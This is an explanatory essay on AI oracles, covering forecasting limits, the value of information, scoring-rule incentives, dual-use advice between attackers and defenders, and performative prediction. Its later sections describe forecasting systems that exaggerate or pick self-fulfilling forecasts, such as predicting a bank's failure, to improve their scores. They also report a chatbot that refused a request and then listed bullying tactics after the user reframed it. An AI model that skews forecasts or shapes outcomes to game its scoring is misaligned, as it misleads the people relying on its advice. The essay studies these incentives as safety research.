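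Chaos also limits how far ahead an oracle could predict, because in a chaotic system small errors in what we know about the present grow exponentially. Suppose the errors double every two days. If we measure the present a thousand times more accurately, we can predict about 20 days further ahead, because the error takes about ten doublings ($2^{10} = 1024$) to grow back to its old size. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days.

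In the real atmosphere, better measurements may help less. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. Measuring smaller and smaller features then extends the forecast by less and less. Suppose that halving the size of the smallest feature we can measure gains five days, and that each further halving gains 63% as much as the previous one, a ratio that follows from a standard theory of turbulence. The gains are 5 days, 3.2 days, 2 days and so on, and they never add up to more than about 13.5 days. (The five days are only for illustration, and some of the atmosphere may not behave this way.) According to Hindustan Times, weather forecasts become random at about 15 days. A superintelligent oracle might get closer to such a limit than today's forecasters do, but it couldn't pass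 it.

People's lives are also hard to predict, for reasons that are less well understood. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers received data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables per family, collected from a child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

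The 160 teams that took part, many of them using machine learning, predicted poorly. The organisers measured $R^2$ on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen. $R^2$ is zero if you predict the average for everybody and one if your predictions are perfect. The best models reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an $R^2$ of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than if you predicted the average. The best models were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

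This is strong evidence that cleverer analysis of those data wouldn't have helped much, but it doesn't show that the lives were unpredictable. Surveys miss a great deal, such as a bad teacher or a quarrel with a landlord, and about 4,000 families is a small sample for learning how 13,000 variables interact. An oracle with far richer data might do better, but most families would have good reason not to hand that data over.

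### How much room is left in world events?

A 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and others is part of the case that forecasters are near the limit of possible accuracy. As Astral Codex Ten recounts it, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on film revenues. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replies that leagues work hard to keep games uncertain, for instance by capping teams' salaries. In sport, the best forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.04 on the Brier scale, whereas Metaculus's professionals beat it by about 0.13 on their questions, which are mostly geopolitical. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated part of this reply by looking separately at games between winning and losing teams, where they found that the markets' advantage was still small.

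Alexander then estimates the ceiling by analogy, on a scale where an average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would score 56. If it improves on them by as much as Samotsvety, a team of elite forecasters, improved on ordinary professionals, it would score 65. If the gap is like the one between people and machines at chess, it would score 85. To illustrate, he imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to something that later happens. AIs with these three scores would, on average, have given it 54%, 56% and 62%.

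These gains are larger than they look because Alexander's figures average over all the events that happen, including those where the AI wrongly lowered its estimate. If a calibrated AI's forecasts vary around the market's 50% with a variance of $v$, its average forecast for events that do happen is $0.5 + 2v$, and its expected Brier score is $0.25 - v$. An average of 54% therefore means a Brier score of 0.23 and a typical disagreement with the market of 14 percentage points, while an average of 62% means a score of 0.19 and a typical disagreement of 24 points.

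Alexander acknowledges that some of the numbers behind his scale are guesses. The chess analogy seems the weakest, because chess has no irreducible uncertainty. He argues that it still indicates how far the best humans tend to be from optimal play. But they may be much closer to optimal in a field where even optimal performance isn't very good.

Skill can also be measured by how far ahead people can forecast. The comparison of superforecasters at 300 days with ordinary forecasters at 60 comes from the research behind Mellers, Stone and colleagues' *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), and measures how reliably people give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. AI Impacts collected two other versions, 300 days against 100 and 400 against 80, from a book and a talk by Philip Tetlock, the project's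 co-leader. In all three versions, ordinary forecasters in 2015 were well short of what was possible.

If errors about politics grow as they do in a chaotic system, greater skill adds time to the forecasting horizon instead of multiplying it. Another improvement of the same size would then extend the superforecasters' horizon by 240 days, from 300 to 540, rather than multiplying it by five again to 1,500.

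Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead, and he blamed the same kind of chaos. His data don't show whether nobody could have predicted the future that far ahead or those experts just didn't understand it well enough. Alexander suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might depend mainly on facts about technology and economics that a good enough mind could work out now. If so, the best possible accuracy could be higher for some distant questions than for next month's vote, though we would have to wait until 2050 to check the answer about jobs.

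### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that human forecasters, unlike human chess players, are already close to the irreducible error. The forecasting contests can test their prediction.

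A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. On the 2026 evidence, the forecasting prediction has not been falsified. The bots on FutureEval have gone from about 20 points behind Metaculus's professionals to a statistical tie. We would expect a tie if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but also if the bots were halfway through a rise to superhuman accuracy. The results so far, including the small change between spring and summer, are consistent with both.

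AI systems would refute the prediction if they beat a team of professionals on geopolitical questions season after season, by a margin well outside the confidence interval. The professionals would need ordinary software, since the prediction allows for it. If the bots led by 10 or 20 points in 2027, it would be hard to argue that people had been near the limit. Several more years of ties, with much stronger models, would be good evidence that people were near it.

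The contests are much worse at testing forecasts of rare events. Prospect, a British magazine, reports that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain bad at predicting infrequent surprises such as revolutions. Suppose each of many countries has a 3% chance of a revolution this year, and an oracle forecasts 3% while experts forecast 1%. A threefold difference in risk could matter a great deal to an embassy, but the oracle's more accurate forecast improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0004 per question. It would take about 1,200 independent questions for the oracle's lead to reach two standard errors. The professionals on FutureEval answered 99 in spring, so an oracle could be far better at such questions for years before anyone could demonstrate it.

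### Where "far better" is plausible

An AI could most plausibly be a far better oracle than any human in mathematics and in other fields where it can search through many candidate answers and reject the bad ones. Human experts in these fields are probably well short of the best possible performance, and AI systems have already solved problems that the experts hadn't.

An oracle could plausibly be far better than doctors at diagnosis when the notes contain the necessary clues, especially for rare diseases that few doctors have seen. Its lead will be smaller when the diagnosis depends on a test that nobody has ordered, although it could recommend the test. For predictions about individuals, such as who will reoffend or do well in a job, past results suggest a modest advantage over experts, and a simple formula can provide much of it. In weather forecasting, even a perfect method might extend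 forecasts by only days.

For world events over the next year, a lead of the size Alexander estimates seems more likely than either a permanent tie or a lead like the one machines have at chess. That would make the oracle the best forecaster available, but it would still be wrong fairly often on questions where the odds are close to even. For events several years away, nobody has good evidence in either direction, and most of the forecasts that could provide it have not come due.

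## What is a better answer worth to someone with a decision to make?

A more accurate answer helps a decision-maker only if it could change their choice. Economists and statisticians measure this benefit as the value of information, which is how much better the decision-maker expects to do with the information than without it. This value depends on the decision as well as the answer, so a forecast that is very valuable to one city can be worthless to another.

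### Three advisers and a barrier

Suppose a city has an 8% chance of a flood this year, and a flood would cost it $100 million. A temporary barrier costs $10 million and would prevent the whole loss. Without advice, the city should not buy the barrier, because its expected loss is $8 million, less than the barrier costs.

Now suppose an adviser warns of 90% of floods but gives a false alarm in 10% of the years without a flood. The city hears a warning with probability $0.08 \times 0.9 + 0.92 \times 0.1 = 0.164$, so putting up the barrier after every warning has an expected cost of 1.64. The adviser misses the other 10% of floods, which adds $0.008 \times 100 = 0.8$. The total expected cost is 2.44.

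| Adviser | Floods caught | False alarms | Expected cost | Gain over no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8 | – |
| Good | 90% | 10% | 2.44 | 5.56 |
| Excellent | 99% | 1% | 0.96 | 7.04 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 7.20 |

Even with a perfect adviser, the city has to pay for the barrier in years when a flood is coming, so no adviser, however intelligent, can be worth more than 7.2 to the city. The good adviser already provides about three-quarters of that. Replacing it with the excellent one saves another 1.48, and replacing that with a perfect one saves only 0.16 more.

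Some advisers have real information but are still worth nothing to the person deciding. For example, if an adviser warns of 60% of floods but also gives a false alarm in half of the dry years, a warning raises the estimated chance of a flood only from 8% to 9.4%. The barrier is worth its price only when the chance is above 10%, so the city should leave it in storage whatever the adviser says. Obeying the warnings would raise the city's expected cost to 8.28.

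The gain doesn't always shrink as advisers improve. If the barrier cost 60, the city should put it up only when the chance of a flood is above 60%. After a warning from the good adviser, the chance is 44%, so the city still wouldn't put up the barrier, and the adviser is worthless. After a warning from the excellent adviser, the chance is 90%, and this adviser saves the city 2.62 out of a possible 3.2. A much better oracle is therefore most valuable where people need to be nearly certain before they act, as with evacuating a city, and human experts can't give them that much certainty.

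### Why a forecasting score doesn't give the value

The city's costs are a way of scoring forecasts. A forecast above 10% costs the city 10, and a lower forecast costs it 100 if there is a flood and nothing if there isn't. This is a proper scoring rule, because an adviser who believes the chance of a flood is 8% can't reduce the city's expected cost by giving a different number. But it isn't strictly proper, because the adviser would do just as well by saying 3%. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that every decision problem is equivalent to some proper scoring rule in this way.

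The Brier score is only one such rule, so an oracle's lead on it can greatly understate or overstate the oracle's value. In the earlier embassy example, the oracle correctly gave a 3% chance of revolution and experts said 1%, but their Brier scores hardly differed. Suppose sending staff home costs 2 and being caught in a revolution costs 100, so the embassy should send them home when the chance of revolution is above 2%. If it believes the experts, it keeps its staff in place, at an expected cost of 3. If it believes the oracle, it sends them home at a cost of 2, which is a third less.

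### Free information for one rational person

On average, hearing an adviser never leaves the city worse off, as long as the city knows how reliable the adviser is and responds sensibly. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967, in answer to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse. We can work out the horse's chance of winning from who is riding it alone, or from everything we know. Ayer asked why we should bet according to the second figure if both are correct relative to their evidence.

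Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's answer. Let $k$ stand for the possible answers to a question, $a$ for the available actions and $U$ for how good the result is. Then

$$\sum_k P(k)\,\max_a E[U(a)\mid k] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_k P(k)\,E[U(a)\mid k]$$

On the left, the decision-maker hears the answer and picks the best action. On the right, they have to pick a single action to cover every possible answer. The left side can't be smaller, because anyone who hears the answer can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. The two sides are equal only when the same action is best whatever the answer is.

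According to Torsell, Frank Ramsey proved a similar result before Good did, in a note he never published, and Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, published a closely related argument in 1931.

The theorem is about expected results, so a false alarm still costs the city 10 in a dry year. The theorem assumes that the information is free, and that the decision-maker has exact probabilities and updates them correctly, which people often fail to do. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who will say only that the chance of a flood is between 5% and 15%.

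Schwarz goes further in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calling the conclusion as usually stated "clearly false". The proof needs assumptions that the usual statement omits, including that asking the question doesn't affect whatever determines how well each action turns out. That assumption is reasonable for questions about rivers, but it fails when an answer changes what it predicts or when a rival knows that you asked.

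Good compared having information with not having it. In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell compared one source of information with another. He proved that one adviser is at least as useful as another for every possible decision if and only if you could imitate the second adviser by adding random noise to the first one's answers. The excellent flood adviser passes this test against the good one, because reversing about 9% of the excellent adviser's messages at random would give you exactly the good adviser's record.

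Most pairs of advisers can't be ranked like this. Suppose a third adviser catches every flood but has 20% false alarms. If the barrier costs 10, the city's expected cost with this adviser is 2.64, slightly worse than the good adviser's 2.44. If the barrier costs 2, the third adviser is much better, at 0.53 against 1.13. So to be better than human experts for every purpose, an oracle would have to give people all the information that the experts' answers do. An oracle that is more accurate on average but misses a few rare disasters that the experts would have caught isn't better for everyone.

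### What happens to those who do it, and what doing it causes

The flood advisers only had to predict the river. With conditional forecasts, even an accurate answer can mislead a decision-maker.

Imagine 200 towns, half of them beside a river and half on higher ground. A permanent barrier cuts a town's yearly chance of flooding by two-thirds, from 30% to 10% beside the river and from 3% to 1% on higher ground. Eighty of the riverside towns have barriers, but only ten of the towns on higher ground do. In an average year, about 8.1 of the 90 towns with barriers flood (9%), compared with about 8.7 of the 110 without (7.9%).

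A system that had learned from these records, and knew only whether a town had a barrier, would forecast a 9% chance of flooding for a town with one and 7.9% for a town without. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and no other forecasts based on the same information would get a better expected Brier score. But a mayor who read the difference as the effect of building a barrier would wrongly conclude that barriers cause floods, when the towns that built them were already in more danger.

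If the system also knows which towns are by the river, it can compare similar towns, and the illusion disappears. This works only when the records include whatever influenced the earlier choices, and often they don't. A highly capable system might well understand what barriers do, but a developer who scores it on predicting the records rewards it for answering 9%.

The same thing can happen with a decision that nobody has made yet. Suppose a council will strengthen its levee only if inspectors find cracks. Then "How likely is a flood if we strengthen the levee?" partly means "How likely is a flood if the inspectors find cracks?" The answer could be alarmingly high even though strengthening the levee helps. The council should ask how likely a flood would be if it strengthened the levee whatever the inspectors found, or if it decided by tossing a coin, since the result of the toss doesn't depend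 on the levee's condition.

### The forecasts that nobody scores

Honest advice about the options not taken is hard to reward, because nobody sees how they would have turned out. This is true of both paid experts and AI systems that developers score in training.

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option and the decision-maker picks the one that looks best. He planned to score the forecasts for the chosen option and cancel the rest. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, a company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

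Traders earn points for improving on the previous forecast. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, where the expert had nothing to add, and the expert earns zero. But the expert could correct the solar forecast and also falsely claim that wind has no chance. The company then chooses solar, the worse investment, and nobody ever checks the claim about wind. The expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, using the version of the Brier score that adds up both outcomes.

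A lone adviser can face the same temptation. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, point out that rewarding accuracy favours options whose results are easy to predict. To adapt their example, suppose flood plan A has a 50% chance of working and plan B is certain to fail. An honest adviser expects a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better) if the engineers choose A. If the adviser instead says A has no chance and B has a 1% chance, the engineers choose B, B fails, and the adviser gets a nearly perfect 0.0001.

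The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this is a general problem, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) restates their result. Suppose a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast and scores a single adviser with a symmetric rule, which treats good and bad outcomes alike. No such rule can guarantee that the adviser both leads them to the best option and is honest about it.

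### Choosing at random to keep advisers honest

Chen and colleagues found that a decision market gives traders a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the company will never choose wind. Two experts who disagree only about wind then expect the same score from any given forecast, so no scoring rule can make both strictly prefer to tell the truth. There are exceptions when there is only one expert, but they are so rare that Chen and colleagues doubt they would be useful.

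If the company gives every option some chance of being chosen, it can restore the expert's incentive to be honest by dividing each score by the probability of the choice it made. Suppose it chooses wind 90% of the time and solar 10%. The expert's correction to the solar forecast counts only one time in ten, but it then counts ten times as much, so it adds 2/9 to the expert's score on average, however likely the company is to choose solar. Claiming that wind has no chance now lowers the expert's expected score by 0.32, so the expert no longer gains by lying.

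Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the students know which question it will be, they neglect the others. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the less likely ones count for more when they are marked, students do best by working equally hard on all of them.

However, the company must sometimes take an option it believes is worse. It can do this rarely, but if the probability is one in a thousand, it has to multiply the score by a thousand, and an adviser's total then depends heavily on a few lucky or unlucky draws. For the city with the good flood adviser, leaving the barrier in storage after a warning costs about 44 on average, against 10 for putting it up. Ignoring 2% of warnings at random would therefore add about 0.7 to the average cost per warning.

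A company testing two versions of a web page can easily choose at random which one each visitor sees. This also shows what each version causes, because nothing about the visitors decided which one they saw. A government can't choose at random whether to evacuate a city, and no adviser would believe a threat to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the promise to randomise may not be credible. An adviser's forecasts matter most for the options that are too dangerous to test, and a score based on outcomes gives the adviser no reason to be accurate about those options.

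### Other ways to get honest advice

The decision-maker can avoid random choices by asking for a recommendation and paying for results. If the company offers one expert a percentage of its profit, the expert will want it to make the better investment. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when the decision-maker always follows the advice, the payment can strictly reward the adviser for naming the best option and for saying how good its result will be on average, but for nothing else about the result. A bonus for correctly forecasting the chance that a dam will burst, for example, would tempt the adviser to recommend a dam whose fate is easy to predict.

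They show that every payment scheme that works amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. Suppose the city rates results from 0 to 100, each share pays a dollar per point, and the first share costs $1, the second $2 and so on. An adviser who expects a result of 60 buys shares until the price reaches $60, so the last price paid reveals the estimate. With several advisers, the city must not let any of them bet against the project, because that adviser would profit from its failure.

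A developer who trains an AI using shares rewards it for bringing about certain outcomes, and so trains it to be an agent rather than an oracle. The scheme also requires the city to rate how good each result was, and the adviser has no reason to avoid any harm the ratings leave out.

Some advisers, such as an engineer whose firm would build the levee, have a stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), by Boutilier, proposes compensating such experts when an honest forecast leads to a decision they dislike, so that they don't gain by misreporting what they believe.

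Another approach is to make experts compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* considers two or more experts in a zero-sum contest, where one expert's gain is another's loss. For each option, the decision-maker believes the most optimistic expert, and then takes the option that looks best. The paper proves that this leads to the best option in every equilibrium (where no expert can do better by changing only their own forecast), and the decision-maker never has to choose at random. The proof assumes that the experts care only about their scores, and developers would have to establish that this is true of an AI.

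*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) avoids deliberate randomness in a different way. Its experts report at the same time without seeing one another's forecasts, so as far as each expert knows, any option could still be chosen. This uncertainty replaces a random draw.

Sometimes the decision-maker can also ask about something the decision won't affect. The temporary barrier doesn't change the height of the river, so the city can score a forecast of the height every year, whether or not it puts up the barrier, and work out for itself what the barrier would save. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a similar method for recommendations. If the action doesn't affect the outcome in question, the decision-maker can score the advice by how well it would have worked, even after ignoring it. But whether a new drug will cure a patient depends on whether the patient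 takes it.

### When someone else is listening

So far only the decision-maker has responded to the advice. That changes when there is an opponent, who may hear the same answer or just know that an oracle is giving answers. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study games between a defender and an attacker in which advice comes from a more knowledgeable AI whose goal is for the defender to do well.

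They begin with a simple treasure hunt. A treasure worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the defender and attacker each search one. If only one of them finds the treasure, that player keeps it all. If both or neither find it, each gets 1/2. Without advice, each gets 1/2 on average. If the AI privately tells the defender where to look, the defender always finds the treasure and has to split it only half the time, when the attacker happens to search the same place. The defender then gets 3/4 on average. If the attacker hears the advice too, both go to the right place and each gets 1/2, the same average as without advice.

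An AI can sometimes help someone more by withholding information than by answering every question in full. In another of their games there are four equally likely situations. In two of them, a defender who knows the situation can guarantee a win, and in the other two an attacker who knows it can. If the AI tells everyone everything, each side wins half the time, the same as with no advice. If it announces the situation only when that helps the defender, and otherwise doesn't reveal which of the other two it is, the defender's expected payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4. But working out what to withhold can be extremely hard. Even in a restricted class of security games, finding the best public disclosure policy is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large cases.

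### An honest private adviser who makes things worse

Private advice can even hurt the person who receives it. In the next game, the defender can guess which of two equally likely situations they are in, or decline to guess. At the same time, the attacker chooses left or right. Each cell of this table gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| Defender's choice | Attacker goes left | Attacker goes right |
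|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without an adviser, guessing is far too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker knows this and goes right, and the defender gets 3.

Now the defender has a private adviser who knows the situation and always wants to help. Whatever the attacker does, the defender gains 1 by guessing correctly instead of declining, so the adviser will always reveal the answer. The attacker can't hear the advice but knows the adviser exists, and so expects a correct guess and goes left. The defender then gets 2, and would do worse by ignoring the advice, because declining would bring only 1.

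The adviser was honest and competent, and the defender used the advice perfectly. The loss of 1 comes entirely from the attacker's response to the adviser's presence. If the defender had consulted the adviser in secret, the attacker would have gone right and the defender would have got 4. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that asking a question changes nothing else. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that information can have negative value between rivals.

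Mattsson and colleagues also give a public version. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who can't tell which makes a minor attack, leaving the defender with a payoff of 2. An AI that can prove the defender is strong will do so when it's true, because that prevents any attack. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and makes a major attack. The defender gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, an average of −3.5. In both games, the AI could avoid the harm by committing in advance never to reveal anything. Without that commitment, nobody would believe it was staying silent regardless of what it knew, because it would have a reason to speak whenever that helped.

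### What the impossibility theorem covers

The paper's main theorem is about advice that takes a great deal of computation to find. It covers zero-sum games in which each side moves once and both know the payoffs. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two gates. The defender loses 4 if the attacker chooses the north gate when it is unguarded, and 2 if the attacker chooses the south gate when it is unguarded. The defender's best plan is to guard the north gate two-thirds of the time, which limits the expected loss to 4/3 whichever gate the attacker chooses.

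An attacker who learns this plan can easily work out the best attack. In the right mix of attacks, the defender's expected loss is the same whichever gate they guard. If $q$ is the chance of attacking the north gate, then $2(1-q) = 4q$, so $q = 1/3$. Anyone could find both plans unaided when there are only two gates. With thousands of options, finding the defender's plan may be too much work for either side, but once someone publishes it, the attacker's plan follows from a set of linear equations, which are much easier to solve.

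By the theorem, therefore, if public advice always gives defenders enough information to find their best plan, it also gives attackers enough to find theirs in every game. The theorem assumes that attackers can compute at least as much as defenders, including the solution to those equations, that the AI can't tell who is asking, and that everyone can read and interpret its answers. It covers almost all games of this type, except for special cases such as those with exact ties.

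The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. "Harm" in the theorem means that the attacker learns the best attack. Even against that attack, a defender who follows the advice still loses no more than 4/3 on average. She misses only the chance to benefit from the attacker's mistakes, and defenders who never read the advice are in more danger. The theorem also rules out only full help without full harm, so an AI might still give defenders most of the help they need while giving attackers much less. Mattsson and colleagues say that their computational model makes it hard to measure such partial trade-offs. They also assume that conflicts are strictly zero-sum, which lets them define help and harm exactly but is true of few real conflicts.

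Companies that run chatbots are familiar with the underlying problem. The paper reports that Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to be the likely victim and asked what to watch out for, the model listed tactics that a bully could also use.

### Ways out

Each assumption of the theorem suggests a way to avoid its conclusion. Mattsson and colleagues focus mostly on letting the AI know whom it is advising. A company can vet its users, as developers already do when they give selected organisations early access to their strongest models. The AI could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easy to answer, or encrypt its advice so that only the defender can read it. But attackers can invent a story or behave well for months, and some will do so if the advice is valuable enough. Vetting also requires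 users to give up some privacy. None of these measures would have helped the defender in the guessing game, where the advice was already private.

Developers could instead deliberately make the advice imperfect, so that neither side can work out an ideal plan. This would make the oracle worse for honest users, and Mattsson and colleagues expect competition between developers to discourage it.

A better oracle is at worst useless to a person whose outcome doesn't depend on how other people respond, as long as that person can use it properly. In a society with both attackers and defenders, its value also depends on who has access and who knows about it. Secret access is best for whoever has it, but there are obvious dangers if rival governments consult secret oracles.

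### What no forecast supplies

All these calculations start from numbers that the oracle didn't provide. For example, someone had to decide whose losses to count in the flood's cost of 100. If the city leaves out the farms downstream, a perfect forecast will help it pursue the wrong goal more efficiently.

In the theory behind Good's theorem, the possible actions are given from the start, and the value of information is the gain from choosing better among them. In practice someone has to come up with the options, and finding a new one can be worth more than choosing better among those already listed. Once the city has the excellent adviser, a barrier at half the price would save it another 0.44 a year, compared with 0.16 for perfect foresight. An oracle could help to invent that barrier, but only if somebody asks it for designs as well as forecasts.

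Someone also has to choose the question. The city asked whether it would flood, but it might never have thought to ask whether its barrier would send the water into the next town. An oracle that answers only what people ask would then not have mentioned it.

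## What happens when an answer changes the thing it predicts?

An oracle can change the outcome it is predicting if that outcome depends on people who trust it and react to its forecasts, such as investors, voters or bank customers. A flood forecast doesn't have this effect on a river. Sociologists call the best-known version of the problem a self-fulfilling prophecy, and machine-learning researchers call the general problem performative prediction, after the title of a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues.

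Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give an example with simple arithmetic. An oracle publishes a forecast of a company's profit, and investors and customers respond. The company then earns 70% of what it would have earned without the forecast, plus 60% of whatever the oracle said. If $b$ is the profit without a forecast and $o$ is the oracle's forecast,

$$\text{profit} = 0.7b + 0.6o$$

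Suppose the company would have earned 6 without a published forecast. If the oracle forecasts 6, the company earns $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong. A forecast of 7.8 would also be wrong, because the company would then earn 8.88. A correct forecast has to satisfy $o = 4.2 + 0.6o$, which gives 10.5.

A forecast is self-consistent if it is correct after people read and react to it. The forecast of 10.5 is perfectly accurate, but it is 75% higher than the profit the company would have made without a forecast. A reader learns what the company will earn, but not how much of that profit is due to the forecast.

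### Several correct forecasts, or none

The company has only one self-consistent forecast because raising the forecast by 1 raises the profit by only 0.6. When people react more strongly to a forecast, there can be several self-consistent ones. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a respected question-answering system that predicts a company's bankruptcy. The prediction makes investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt.

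A bank might have a 5% chance of failing after a calm forecast and a 99% chance after an alarming one. An oracle could then correctly forecast either 5% or 99%. Over many such banks, always giving either forecast would be perfectly calibrated.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, favours the alarming forecast because the bank's failure after that forecast is more certain than its survival after the calm one. An honest forecast of $p$ has an expected score of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one. An oracle that chooses its forecasts to maximise its accuracy will therefore forecast the failure and thereby cause it, even if it never lies and has no desire for banks to fail. If a calm forecast had reduced the risk to 0.5%, the same oracle would have said "0.5%" and the bank would probably have survived.

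Sometimes no forecast is correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. In the paper's simplified model, the outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. So the outbreak happens if the forecast is 50% or lower, and doesn't if the forecast is higher.

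The abrupt threshold causes this. If the real chance of an outbreak fell steadily from 100% to 0% as the forecast rose from 0% to 100%, a forecast of 50% would be correct. A standard theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast whenever the outcome's probability changes continuously with the forecast.

### Why proper scoring rules stop being proper

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, the real probability is some function $f(p)$ of the forecast $p$, and the expected score becomes

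$$(p - f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1 - f(p))$$

Now the oracle can also lower the second term by making the outcome easier to predict, so a slightly dishonest forecast can score better than an honest one. Suppose 70% is the only self-consistent forecast of a bank run, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the real chance by 0.2 points. If the oracle honestly forecasts 70%, its expected score is 0.21. If it forecasts 77%, the real chance rises to about 71%, and its expected score improves to about 0.207.

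For straight-line reactions like this one, the exaggeration in the best-scoring forecast equals the forecast's influence times its distance from 50%. Here that is $0.2 \times 27$, or about 5 points. An oracle that hardly anyone listens to can gain almost nothing by exaggerating. If people start to rely on an oracle because it is better than any expert, its influence grows, and so does its incentive to misreport.

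*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem in every case. For smooth scoring rules and a broad class of smooth reactions to the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at the edge of the possible range, such as 0% or 100%. In simulations of 948 random reactions to forecasts of questions with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10, which is large enough to matter.

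One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. When the forecast is $p$, the real chance of a run is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

This table gives the real chance, and the oracle's expected Brier score, for a few forecasts.

| Published chance of a run | Real chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
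| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, but none of them gets the best score. The oracle scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run very likely but still overstates the danger. Under the logarithmic rule, which sets no limit on the penalty for false certainty, the best-scoring forecast is instead about 97%, which makes the real chance about 94%.

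A different scoring rule can help with yes-or-no questions. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation in its model of expert prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that if the forecast's influence has a known limit, some rule will keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the user wants.

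But the rules they construct would be hard to use. Suppose each point in the forecast can move the real chance by half a point, and the user will accept an error of one percentage point. Their rule makes accuracy about 65 times as important near 67% as near 50%. If the user will accept only half a point of error, the ratio is over 4,000, and a model trained with that rule might learn very little about events whose chances are near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves such accuracy has this kind of imbalance. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can make the error as small as the user wants. Even for yes-or-no questions, their rules still favour one of the extreme self-consistent forecasts over the others.

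### Which training methods reward influence

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a start-up is building a machine that will predict everything for everyone. An intern points out that the machine may have several valid predictions for the same question, each leading to a different future, and must choose among them. Whether it will choose the most predictable future depends on how the start-up trains it.

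One way to train a forecasting system is to publish its forecasts, wait for the outcomes, and adjust the system towards whatever scored well. Suppose it gives many banks a 5% chance of failing and many others 99%. If the 99% forecasts cause those banks to fail, they will score better than the 5% forecasts, and training will push the system towards predicting failure. This can happen even if the system has no concept of influencing anybody. Developers can create the same incentive without adjusting the system, by releasing several versions and keeping the one with the best record. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that rules out both practices for this reason.

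Another method is to retrain the system from time to time to match past outcomes, ignoring how other forecasts would have changed them. For the company, the forecast would go from 6 to 7.8, then 8.88 and 9.53, and eventually settle at 10.5. The forecast still influences the profit, but training never rewards the system for that influence.

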